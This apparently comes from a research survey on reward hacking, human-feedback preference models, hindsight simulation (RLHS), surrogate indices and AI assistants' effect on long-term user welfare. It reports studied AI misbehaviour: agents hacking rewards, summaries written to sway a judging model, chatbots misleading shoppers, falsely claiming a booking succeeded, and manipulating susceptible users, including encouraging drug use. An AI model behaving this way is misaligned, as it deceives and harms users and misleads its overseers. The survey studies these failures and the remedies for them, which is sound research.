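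The overseer's forecasts do not need to be perfect. When the researchers added random noise to them in the grid task, the agent had to look several steps ahead to solve the task at all. When it looked too far ahead, the agent hacked again, but even with a lot of noise it behaved as intended over a range in between. Very noisy forecasts were worse for safety than none, since agents without forecasts hacked less.

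An overseer might try to improve a forecast by observing what follows from each action. In the loan task, the researchers had a second, frozen copy of the model read the agent's summary and make the decision, which they used as the forecast. Hacking returned because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen model. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want the forecast to depend on whether a plan makes sense to the overseer, not on how it turned out. An overseer who scored every action by its real outcome would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning.

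For a goal a year away, the agent therefore depends on what the overseer can foresee today. Heath tested whether a learned model could supply the forecasts in the grid task. The agent's reward was one classifier's estimate of the probability of intended behaviour minus another's estimate of the probability of hacking. The best agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of runs, and Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The best agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study.

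## Can people judge long-term results from what they see now?

Most reward models learn from people who compare two pieces of behaviour before they know how either will turn out. People may choose based only on what they saw, or also on what they expect to happen next. Developers have to assume one or the other when they turn the choices into a reward. If the choices depend on expectations, a system can also win approval by raising those expectations.

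### Reward collected or decisions made

Developers usually compare segments of behaviour several steps long by applying the Bradley-Terry formula, with each segment's total reward as its score. This total, Σr, is called the **partial return**.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people also consider where a segment starts and ends. They describe two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because only the scrape has been penalized so far, but most people would probably prefer the second.

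Their alternative is **regret**, which measures how far the decisions in a segment fell short of the best available ones:

regret = Σ (V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ))

Here V* and Q* are the values if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. The formula for preferences stays the same, except that negative regret replaces the partial return. If nothing in the task is random, the regret is the best return available at the start minus the sum of the reward collected and the best return still available at the end.

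Suppose a delivery van is six moves from its destination. Each move costs 1, each coin earns 1 and then disappears, and arriving earns 50. The best return from the start is 44. Two clips of two moves each then compare as follows:

| Clip | Partial return | Best return from the end of the clip | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives away from the destination and collects two coins | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| Drives towards the destination | −2 | 46 | 0 |

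The formula gives an 88% chance that people will prefer the coins if it uses partial return, but the direct route if it uses regret.

A developer who assumes the wrong model of how people choose will misread their choices. If people prefer the direct route because it is the better decision, fitting a reward with the partial-return model makes each move towards the destination look rewarding in itself. If people prefer the coins because they count only what the van has collected, fitting a reward with the regret model makes the detour look like the best decision, perhaps by valuing each coin at more than 2.

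Knox and colleagues tested both formulas on 1,812 choices by 50 people, who had first learned to drive a van on a similar grid. Regret predicted the choices better, but neither formula was very accurate. Based on the reported errors, the regret formula typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the answer people gave, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. Fitting regret also led to near-optimal driving more often than fitting partial return when there were only about 18 to 90 choices to learn from, but both formulas were good enough with several hundred.

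### What the choices leave open

If people judge by partial return, some questions about long-term goals can't be answered from the data. Knox and colleagues prove that when each segment is a single step, as is usual in training language models, the discount factor has no effect on people's choices, so even unlimited comparisons would contain no information about how much later results should count.

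Adding a constant to the reward for every step also leaves choices between equally long segments unchanged, but it can reverse what the van should do. If the reward is −1 per move, the van should reach its destination as quickly as possible. Adding 2 makes the reward +1 per move, so the van collects the most reward by never arriving.

Luck causes a similar problem. Suppose a bet has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. People who judge by results will prefer a win to no bet, and no bet to a loss, whether a win pays 9 or 11. Their preferences therefore don't show whether the bet is worth taking, which it is only if a win pays more than 10. If people judge by regret instead, they still count a good decision as good when it turns out badly, so we can tell from their choices whether the bet was worth taking.

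*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but developers fit a model that assumes they judge by partial return, as most developers do. The fitted score then estimates the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action in each state and negative for the others. Using the exact optimal advantage as a reward would do no harm, because it is equivalent to potential-based shaping with the optimal value function, V*, as the potential.

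However, an estimate can be slightly off. If the best actions score just above zero, the agent may loop forever to keep collecting reward, and if they score just below zero, it may end a task that it should continue. In 1,080 simulated runs, mistakenly using the scores as rewards performed differently from choosing the highest-scoring action in only 75 cases. In 73 of those, whether the most rewarding loop gave positive or negative reward correctly predicted which method would do better.

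The 2023 paper also offers an explanation for why chatbots improve when developers train them on one response at a time. Unlike a reward for a single response, an advantage includes the response's effects on the rest of the conversation, but only as far as the person judging the response foresaw them.

How developers ask for a judgment also affects what it means. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) found that people followed either formula closely if the researchers showed them its calculated figures or trained them to use it. Showing the figures is impractical because it requires knowing the true reward. People trained on one of the formulas did not follow it when they moved to a new task, possibly because they were tired. Changing only the question had a significant effect in some settings but not others.

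Regret also assumes that the judge knows the best course of action. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which a robot on a grid should reach a treasure to its right. A judge who wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right may prefer a step to the left. A developer who fits a regret model to that preference would then conclude that something on the left is valuable.

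Marklund and Van Roy instead model the choice as the reward collected plus the judge's own estimate of what will follow:

score = Σr + V(final state)

If the reward r and the value estimate V are fitted separately, a person's mistaken belief about the future can affect V while r still reflects their goal. This provably works if a reward function can express the person's goals and their choices are consistent with some belief about the future. Standard reward models for chatbots do not separate r from V, so a response that creates a false belief can earn a higher score.

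### When people reward an agent as they watch

People can also reward an agent directly while it works. Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* describes experiments in which trainers pressed one key to give a reward of 1 and another to give −1. Trainers tend to give more positive than negative reward. In earlier experiments, 45 out of 46 did so, including some whose agents played Tetris very badly.

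This generosity creates what Knox and Stone call "positive circuits", loops in which the agent earns more praise than criticism. Like the agent that padded its work, an agent in such a loop can earn more by repeating it than by finishing. At a discount factor of 0.99, an endless loop that earns an average of 0.5 per step has a discounted return of 50, more than a trainer can give with a few key presses at the goal.

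Knox and Stone fitted reward models to feedback from 19 people who had taught a simulated car to climb a hill. They trained new agents on these models with different discount factors (γ). All 19 models led to the worst possible performance at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. Yet with every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward at γ = 1 than at γ = 0.

Those people had taught agents that considered only immediate reward, and they might have taught far-sighted agents differently. So in a second experiment, 42 people each trained an agent in a small maze, using one of five discount factors. Success again fell as the discount factor rose, and 35 of the 42 reward models contained a loop that an agent could repeat for a net gain in reward.

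*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) later reported a way to train far-sighted agents. When an agent reached the goal, Knox and Stone returned it to the start without ending the task, so reaching the goal no longer cut off future praise. Performance was then generally high at every discount factor below 1. Some evidence also suggested that far-sighted agents learned where the goal was and not just which moves to make, which would help them if the maze changed. But performance fell when agents mainly updated values near their current position, as many practical methods do in larger tasks.

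Setting γ to 0 also prevents the loops, but then, as with MONA, the agent is only as far-sighted as the person rewarding it.

### Approval before the outcome

To take the future into account, a judge has to forecast it, often using information from the system they are judging. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, study this problem in conversations where a chatbot gives advice and the user then makes a decision. Utility, U, is the discounted sum of the rewards the user receives after the conversation. The researchers distinguish two ways to estimate it:

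- **foresight value** = the average U if the world is as the user believes after the conversation
- **hindsight value** = the average U if the world is as a separate world model predicts

In both cases, the user acts on their own beliefs. The foresight value also depends on the results those beliefs predict, so a chatbot can raise it by making the user too optimistic.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the only one on sale has a 20% chance of having it. Buying a suitable television is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. With invented figures for the customer's beliefs, an honest and a misleading answer compare as follows:

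| Chatbot's answer | Customer's estimate that it is 8K | Decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It probably isn't 8K | 20% | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| It is 8K | 95% | Buys it | 0.9 | −0.6 |

If the customer rates the conversation straight away, the misleading answer gets the better rating. A reward model can learn this preference accurately, and training will then produce more misleading answers. This is a form of overoptimisation in which the chatbot also influences the judgments its reward depends on.

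Liang and colleagues' remedy is **Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation** (RLHS). A world model simulates what the user decides and what happens next, and the judge sees the simulated outcome before choosing between two conversations.

### Testing hindsight on shopping advice

The researchers tested RLHS in a simulated online shop, and also on restaurant recommendations and course advice. In each conversation, the customer had one essential requirement and chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see the full listings, but the customer had to ask about the features. Some listings left a feature unspecified.

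The language model Llama 3.1 70B played the customer, judged the conversations and simulated the results. For each of the three tasks, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons to train two smaller models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, as chatbots, and 1,000 for validation. In one version, the judge compared two conversations as soon as they ended. In the main hindsight version, the judge compared them after being told whether the chosen item met the requirement.

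The researchers measured the true utility of each decision as follows:

- U = 0 if the customer buys nothing
- U = −1 if the item does not meet the requirement
- U = lowest price of a suitable item / price paid, if the item does meet it

For example, a customer who pays $1,860 for a suitable television when another costs $1,438 gets a utility of 0.77.

The table shows the shopping results for Llama 2 7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. DPO trains a model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

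| Training method | When the judge gave feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Right after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

When the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero, meaning customers would have been better off buying nothing. In one conversation, this chatbot recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although the listing did not specify the resolution, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a $1,438 television that met the requirement.

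Restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same pattern with Llama 3 8B. Training with immediate feedback increased satisfaction but reduced true utility, while training with hindsight improved utility. The effects also extended beyond the training tasks. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama 3 8B averaged 0.44 before training on the shop, 0.43 after training with immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

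Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop with a chatbot based on Llama 3 8B. Each participant received a requirement, asked questions, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and could return it. All participants rated the service again.

| Measure | Chatbot trained with immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
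|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants' first ratings of the chatbots were almost identical, although one chatbot gave much worse advice. For the chatbot trained with immediate feedback, there was no significant correlation between these ratings and the true utility of participants' decisions. A developer who looked only at the first ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

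### How far hindsight can help

The human study is good evidence that immediate approval can be misleading, but much weaker evidence about long-term welfare. Participants spent about five minutes on an imaginary purchase, with a requirement the researchers gave them, and learned the result almost immediately. Only trials that follow people's well-being over time could test longer-term effects.

The chatbots were also small by current standards, and a language model supplied all the training judgments. In a separate check, the language model's preferences matched those of most human participants in all ten scenarios tested, and its purchasing decisions matched theirs 95% of the time. Ten shopping scenarios are too few to show that its judgments would match people's on more personal or complicated decisions.

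Seeing how one decision turned out can also fail to reveal a better alternative. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and learned that it met the requirement, but not that the cheaper one would have too. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of hindsight may still encourage a chatbot to withhold information. When they tested a version in which the judge saw all the relevant information, satisfaction and utility matched more closely.

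The method also depends on the world model. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in this model give the chatbot no incentive to mislead people, provided the simulated results do not depend on the chatbot's claims. When they used the chatbot's own 7B model to simulate the results, true utility under PPO was still positive, at 0.12. But a consistent error could still teach the chatbot to give bad advice. If the world model underestimated a medicine's long-term side effects, training would favour recommending it even if the chatbot was honest about what it knew. The shop's product data already contained the facts needed to judge a purchase, but no such data exist for the results of a career choice ten years later.

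The simulation also has to run far enough into the future. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping after N steps shrinks exponentially as N grows, but it can stay large for many steps. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible return is 100, and the bound on this error is about 73 after 30 steps and below 1 after 500.

This approach conflicts with Farquhar and colleagues' advice not to base approval in MONA on results. Which approach is safer depends on what the judge can check. An overseer who can read software tests can assess them before anyone runs them, but a shopper who has to rely on the chatbot for the facts cannot assess its advice in the same way.

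### Training on users' own ratings

Real users can be even easier to influence than paid judges, because a chatbot can adapt to each of them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes chatbots trained on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. One chatbot told a recovering heroin user that a small dose was fine before a stressful evening. Another claimed to have booked a restaurant table although the booking system had failed.

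When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, the chatbot learned to recognise them from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Standard tests often showed no increase in flattery or toxic language, so developers could easily miss the problem.

The simulated users may not represent the public. Williams and colleagues claim only that some real users could plausibly give such feedback, partly because people may approve of an answer before its harmful effects appear. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the behaviour. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in others the chatbots learned subtler forms of manipulation.

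## How can a long-term outcome be estimated from short-term data?

A company that changes its product usually has to decide whether to keep the change long before it knows the lasting effects. Immediate ratings can mislead, as they did in Liang and colleagues' shopping study. The company can instead measure what people do in the first days or weeks and use older records to estimate what such behaviour usually leads to. Economists and online platforms have tested this approach on real decisions, and it sometimes gets even the direction of an effect wrong.

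### The surrogate index

In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several surrogates into one forecast of the long-term outcome. Their method needs two datasets. The first comes from a new experiment and records each person's short-term results and whether they received the treatment (the change under test), but not the long-term outcome. The second contains older records of both short-term and long-term results, but no information about the treatment.

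From the older records, researchers estimate the average long-term outcome, Y, for people with given surrogates, S, and background characteristics, X, such as age:

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment. If chance decided who received the treatment, the estimated effect is a simple difference:

estimated effect = average index with the treatment − average index without it

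If the index is a weighted sum of the surrogates, this is the same as multiplying each weight γ by the treatment's effect on that surrogate:

estimated effect = γ₁ × (effect on S₁) + γ₂ × (effect on S₂) + …

Suppose that, in the records of a language-learning app, each extra session in a user's first week predicts 0.5 more days of use in the sixth month. The company tests a new daily reminder, which adds two sessions in the first week. The index predicts that the reminder will lead to 2 × 0.5 = 1 more day of use in the sixth month.

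This prediction is correct on average under three assumptions. **Unconfoundedness** means that, among people with the same background, nothing that affects the results also influenced who received the treatment. Random assignment guarantees this. **Surrogacy** means that whether a person received the treatment adds nothing to the forecast once we know their surrogates and background. The reminder must therefore affect later use only through first-week sessions, and no hidden factor may influence both the sessions and later use. **Comparability** means that people with the same surrogates and background have, on average, the same long-term outcomes in the older records and in the experiment.

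Athey and colleagues prove that no one can tell from these two datasets whether the assumptions hold, because no record contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome.

### The index as a value function

The surrogate index is in effect a value function, with the surrogates and background variables as the state and the long-term outcome as the return. Using it in place of outcomes that have not yet been observed is a form of bootstrapping, which reduces noise but can introduce bias.

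The assumptions also have counterparts in reinforcement learning. Surrogacy corresponds to the requirement that the state contain everything about the past that still matters. In the key task, a critic whose input did not include whether the agent had the key gave no credit for picking it up. An index that omits some of a treatment's effects makes the same kind of error.

Comparability resembles the condition that a value function is valid only for the policy that produced its data. The app's old records show what happened after a busy first week to users who never got the reminder, but if the company keeps the reminder, users will go on receiving it for the next six months. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) points out that such continued exposure is common in online experiments and can violate surrogacy. It also cites a 2024 method that treats an experiment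 as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, and extrapolates from one time period to the next.

### A test on job training

Athey and colleagues tested the index on Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a job assistance programme for welfare recipients in California in the 1980s. In Riverside, a randomised trial compared 4,405 people in the programme with 1,040 outside it. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

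The researchers set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to predict them. They built the index from the records of 13,725 people in three other places, without using who had been in the programme there. The surrogates were employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first few quarters.

| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (points) | Index estimate of the nine-year effect (points) |
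|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With six quarters of data, the index gave an estimate close to the true effect. Extending the early effect over the full period would have given an estimate nearly twice as large as the true effect. The index estimate also had about half the standard error of the nine-year result.

Estimating the nine-year average was somewhat easier than it looks, because that average includes the first six quarters, which account for about 2 of the 6.4 points. A researcher without the long-term results also would not have known to wait for six quarters instead of one.

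Because the trial had also recorded long-term outcomes, Athey and colleagues could test the assumptions. With six quarters of data, they found no significant violation of surrogacy, but comparability still failed. The estimate was accurate anyway, though this doesn't guarantee that an estimate for another programme would be. The same six quarters would have been consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points without assuming surrogacy, and from −7.6 to +19.4 points without assuming comparability.

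Athey and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers build a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. Researchers evaluating a new job-training programme could then use an index that had already worked for similar programmes.

### The surrogate paradox

Suppose the app's reminder also annoys people. The annoyance does not change how often they open the app in the first week, but it reduces use in the sixth month by 1.5 days. The true effect is then 2 × 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.5 days, while the index still predicts +1 day. This is an example of the **surrogate paradox**, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that predicts good outcomes but worsens the outcome.

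Adding a second surrogate, whether users switch off notifications, could fix the forecast. Suppose the old records show that, among users with the same number of sessions, those who switch off notifications use the app five fewer days in the sixth month. If the reminder leads an extra 30% of users to switch them off, the index becomes 2 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5, which is correct. But the company has to think of measuring how many users switch off notifications before it knows about the harm.

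Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. If clicks on informative advertisements usually lead to purchases, an index based on clicks alone will overrate a clickbait advertisement. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website to the index should reduce the error.

Hidden factors can also cause the paradox. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of free time, which makes people use a streaming service more now and keep their subscription longer. If free time accounts for most of the link between sessions and later use, an extra session might add only 0.1 days instead of 0.5, and the index would predict five times the true benefit.

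The sign can be wrong even if the treatment affects later use only through sessions. Bibaut and colleagues describe a change that raises engagement among people who were going to stay anyway and slightly lowers it among those likely to leave. With invented figures for the app, it might look like this:

| Users | Share | Change in first-week sessions | Change in later use (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
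| Committed | 80% | +3 | 0 |
| Likely to leave | 20% | −2 | −2 |
| Average | | +2 | −0.4 |

The average number of sessions again rises by two, so the index predicts +1 day, although no user gains anything in the long term.

### How often do effects change sign?

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Large platforms run tens of thousands of experiments a year, most of them far too short to show the long-term results the platforms care about. A typical problem is to use seven days of clicks, comments and return visits to predict how a new ranking method will affect the number of daily users in six months.

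Most of the experts did not think changes of sign were a common problem, and they thought published work exaggerates it because reversals make better stories. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

The largest comparison the workshop cites comes from Netflix and covers 200 tests with 1,098 test groups. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared conclusions from an index based on the first 14 days with conclusions from results measured at day 63, and found that they agreed about 95% of the time. This simple index used early values of the same measure it was meant to predict. According to Sigerson and colleagues, it is often hard to do better with a more elaborate index.

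Agreement of 95% is less impressive if most tests show no clear effect. If only 5 of every 100 changes were worth launching, a rule that rejected every change would also be right 95% of the time. The index identified only 65% to 79% of the Netflix tests whose day-63 results justified a launch.

Sigerson and colleagues also collected cases in which the sign did change:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
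|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only the most relevant notifications | People spent less time on the site | After a year, they spent more time than the comparison group |
| Facebook removed quality checks, including one against clickbait, from some users' rankings | After a month, activity was higher by most measures | After two years, activity was lower |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher than in the comparison group |

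In another case, Microsoft deliberately showed some Bing users worse search results. At first they made more effort to refine their searches, which could look like greater engagement, but they gradually came back less often.

All four changes affected the quality of what people saw. The experts consider reversals more likely in that area, in pricing, and in games that raise revenue quickly but drive players away. A general rate of reversals is therefore a poor guide for a company testing a change in quality. The Netflix comparison also ended after nine weeks, too early to detect a reversal that takes a year or two.

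An effect can grow or shrink over time without changing sign. When Pinterest added notification badges to its app, the initial 7% increase in daily users shrank to 2.5%. When the music service Pandora experimented with showing more advertisements, the effects after a year could be more than double those after two months. Either change could reverse a decision if the company has to weigh the effect against a cost.

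The experts acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop. Their view that reversals are rare is based partly on experience inside their companies, which outsiders can't check.

### Precise estimates of the wrong number

An index can give a wrong estimate with a narrow confidence interval. Suppose first-week sessions explain 4% of the variation in later use of the language app. The index then varies less between people than their later use does, so the reminder's estimated effect has a standard error √0.04 = 0.2 times as large as if the effect were measured directly. If the direct standard error were 0.5 days, the index's would be 0.1 days. Its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.8 to 1.2 days, even though the true effect is −0.5 days.

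The same thing happened in the job-training test, where the true nine-year effect was 6.4 points. With one quarter of data, the index estimate was 1.1 points with a standard error of 0.3, which gives an interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.7.

Sigerson and colleagues explain that such intervals account for ordinary sampling error but not error from hidden confounding. They expect this confounding on most platforms, since active users differ from others in many ways that companies can't measure. In the Pandora experiment, several methods based on ordinary user records gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, some with the wrong sign. Such an index may still help a company choose between changes, but its interval gives little indication of how far the estimate could be from the truth.

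### When a company targets the surrogate

A surrogate can also stop predicting the long-term outcome because a company starts to optimise it, which is the same overoptimisation that affects learned rewards. One workshop participant described a platform where engagement after 7 days had predicted engagement after 60 days in past experiments. A team could raise 7-day engagement by sending everyone a notification every seven days. People would then visit because of the notification rather than because they found the service useful, so 7-day engagement would no longer predict 60-day engagement.

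Even if nobody tries to exploit the index, a company that tests thousands of changes and launches those with the highest predicted benefit will tend to choose changes whose benefit the index overestimates. Q-learning similarly tends to choose actions whose value it overestimates.

Athey and colleagues argue that using several surrogates makes the estimate harder to game, and they compare such gaming to schools teaching to the test. The data used to make the estimate also goes out of date. According to Sigerson and colleagues, an index learned from older notification experiments can become misleading as companies change the kind of notifications they test.

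### Correcting for a hidden factor

In *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, Hung and Chen (2026) developed a method for cases where a hidden factor affects both the surrogates and the long-term outcome. They tested it on Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. Participants earn less at first because they are training instead of working. In ordinary records, however, low early earnings are often a sign of lower ability, which also predicts low earnings later. The standard index therefore underestimates the programme's benefit.

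The method uses two extra measurements that reflect the hidden factor. The first, W, must not affect the treatment or the surrogates, or be affected by them. For W, Hung and Chen used whether a person had a high-school equivalency certificate. The second, Z, must not directly affect later earnings once the surrogates, background and hidden factor are known. For Z, they used whether the person's first language was English.

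A certificate is only a rough measure of ability, so adding it to the standard index corrects little. Hung and Chen instead look for a function h that satisfies this equation in the older records:

E[Y | Z, S, X] = E[h(W, S, X) | Z, S, X]

The simple linear version they used has two steps. The first predicts W from the surrogates, the background characteristics and Z. The second predicts later earnings from the surrogates, the background characteristics and the predicted W. Using the prediction removes the random error in W, which lets the second step separate the effect of early earnings from the effect of ability. The estimated long-term effect is the difference in average h between the two groups in the experiment.

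The table shows the estimated effect on weekly earnings in the fourth year:

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term experiment | $15.30 | $5.49 |
| Standard index | $7.05 | $3.70 |
| Standard index with W and Z added | $7.30 | $3.69 |
| Hung and Chen's method | $16.43 | $7.92 |

The new estimate is much closer to the experimental result, but its 95% interval runs from about $1 to $32 and also includes the standard index's estimate, so this single success is weak evidence. Hung and Chen also created their two datasets by randomly splitting one experiment, so the datasets were automatically comparable. A person's first language may well affect later earnings directly, for example through employers' preferences, which would violate the condition on Z.

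The method still assumes that the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the surrogates, so it would not detect the 1.5 days of use that the app loses by annoying people.

### Learning from past experiments

A company that has run many randomised experiments can also use them to deal with hidden factors, because each experiment changes the number of sessions for reasons unrelated to users' free time. If the experiments that added more sessions also led to more later use, the slope of that relationship estimates how much later use an extra session causes.

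Confounding can return when experiments have tiny effects, as most do. If one group happens to include more people with free time, both its sessions and its later use will be higher. Sigerson and colleagues note that this produces strong relationships between the two even among fake experiments, in which researchers shuffle the groups at random and no treatment has any effect.

Bibaut and colleagues solve this by splitting the users in each experiment and measuring the effect on sessions in one part and the effect on later use in another, so that chance differences in the two measurements are no longer correlated. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) extends the approach to nonlinear relationships. Both versions can also allow for some direct effects, such as annoyance, if another short-term measurement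 reflects them well enough.

Hartog and colleagues treat each past experiment, rather than each user, as one data point, using 196 experiments from the delivery company DoorDash. Surrogacy and comparability clearly failed a joint test on these data, because the effects of treatments developed differently over time from the outcomes themselves. Their method finds past experiments whose early effects followed a pattern similar to the new experiment's, and uses them to predict the effect on day 55 from the effects on days 6 to 19.

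The method predicted the results of later experiments more accurately than two surrogate methods that also used only group averages. Hartog and colleagues could not compare it with the standard surrogate index, which needs data on individual users. The method relies on similar past experiments, so it is little help with a new kind of product.

A company can also directly test how well a short-term measure guides its decisions. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix used 123 past tests to estimate what it would have gained in the long term by launching changes according to different short-term measures. Netflix adopted a new measure that did better than the existing one, and went on to calculate it for 257 tests.

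### Why some experiments have to run for longer

All these methods need some long-term experimental results to show whether they work. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company can't validate an index without such results. To check the app's index, after the first week the company would record the predicted effect of +1 day, leave the experiment running for six months, and compare the prediction with the measured effect. If it measured an effect of −0.5 days with a standard error of 0.5, the gap would be about three standard errors, enough to reject the prediction. With a standard error of 1, the same gap could easily be chance. According to the workshop, many real checks are too small to detect such failures.

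Even a few long experiments are useful for checking an index, but learning an index from experiments alone takes at least as many experiments as the index has components. The experiments also need to resemble the changes the company wants to predict, because an index that works for changes to notifications may fail for changes to ranking.

The experiments that companies continue are not a random sample. Teams usually stop a test early if the effect is very large, especially if it is clearly harmful, so there is less evidence on whether an index predicts harm as well as it predicts benefit. Teams also keep updating the product during some long experiments, so they can't tell from the final result which change caused it.

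### Retention and revenue are not welfare

Most evidence from platforms concerns whether people keep using a service and how much money it makes. The Facebook and YouTube cases suggest that low-quality content can eventually reduce use, but they do not show whether the people who stayed were better off. A user may leave an app because it quickly solved their problem, or keep using one they wish they could quit.

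The job-training studies measured employment and earnings, which are closer to well-being but still only part of it. The same formulas would work with well-being as the long-term outcome if someone had recorded the early surrogates and a suitable measure of later well-being for the same people. Retention could instead serve as a surrogate for well-being only if the surrogacy assumption held for that pair too, and it would fail for any change that keeps people coming back by making the product harder to give up.

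## Should AI assistants be trained for their users' long-term welfare?

Retention and revenue don't measure how people's lives are going, so a company that wants its assistant to benefit users in the long term has to choose another measure. That choice affects which advice counts as good. Trials so far give little reason to think that general-purpose assistants improve people's lives for long, and training on results that arrive months later would bring its own risks.

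### What to measure

Researchers measure welfare in at least five ways. **Momentary feeling** is a person's mood at the time. **Life satisfaction** is their overall judgment of their life, usually from a questionnaire. **Regret**, in the everyday sense, is wishing they had chosen differently. **Progress** is how far they have come towards goals they set themselves. **Flourishing** is how well they function, including meaning, relationships and personal growth, even when they don't feel good.

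Suppose an accountant tells an assistant that she would like to work with patients, and asks whether to leave her secure job and train as a nurse. One answer reassures her that her job is fine, and she stays. Another encourages her to retrain, and she does. With invented scores from 0 to 10, the results might look like this:

| Measure | Stays | Retrains |
|---|---|---|
| Mood on the evening of the conversation | 8 | 5 |
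| Life satisfaction after one year | 7 | 5 |
| Progress towards working with patients after one year | 0 | 5 |
| Regret after five years (lower is better) | 2 | 2 |
| Meaning after five years | 5 | 9 |
| Close relationships after five years | 8 | 5 |

The reassuring answer does better on mood and on satisfaction after a year, when she would otherwise be studying and short of money. The encouraging answer does better on progress. Which does better on flourishing depends on the weights given to meaning and relationships. If they count equally, retraining leads 7 to 6.5, but if relationships count double, staying leads 7 to 6.3.

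We can't choose between the two answers by asking which one she would regret, because her preferences change with her life. If she leaves accounting, then after some years on a ward she cares more about meaning than money and is glad she left. She would also be glad she stayed, because more years of accounting would lead her to value her security and her evenings with friends. An ordinary value function assumes a fixed reward, but here the advice changes how she judges the result. A company could use the preferences she had when she asked, but it would then ignore everything she learned later.

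*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines well-being as how far an interaction supports a person's functioning and life outcomes over a longer period. It also points out that people get used to improvements, so a lift in mood may not last. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, divides well-being into thinking and learning, relationships, emotions, and identity and agency. Neither definition includes a way to trade one part against another.

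### What trials have found

People often act on a chatbot's advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) studied a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the first group said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Among people with the most severe problems, the figure was still 62%.

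The advice did not make them better off than the control group. On a combined score from several questionnaires, they did 0.09 points worse immediately after the conversation. At the follow-up the gap was 0.02 points, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04, so there was no clear difference. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user helped slightly, by 0.05 points, but did not raise the result above the control group's. Since both groups talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. It also tested only a single conversation.

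People who followed the advice improved more than people who did not, and people who followed tips about their hobbies also improved more than those who ignored them. Motivated people may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better later. A company that trained its assistant on users' later well-being without a control group could therefore reward it for having motivated users rather than for giving good advice.

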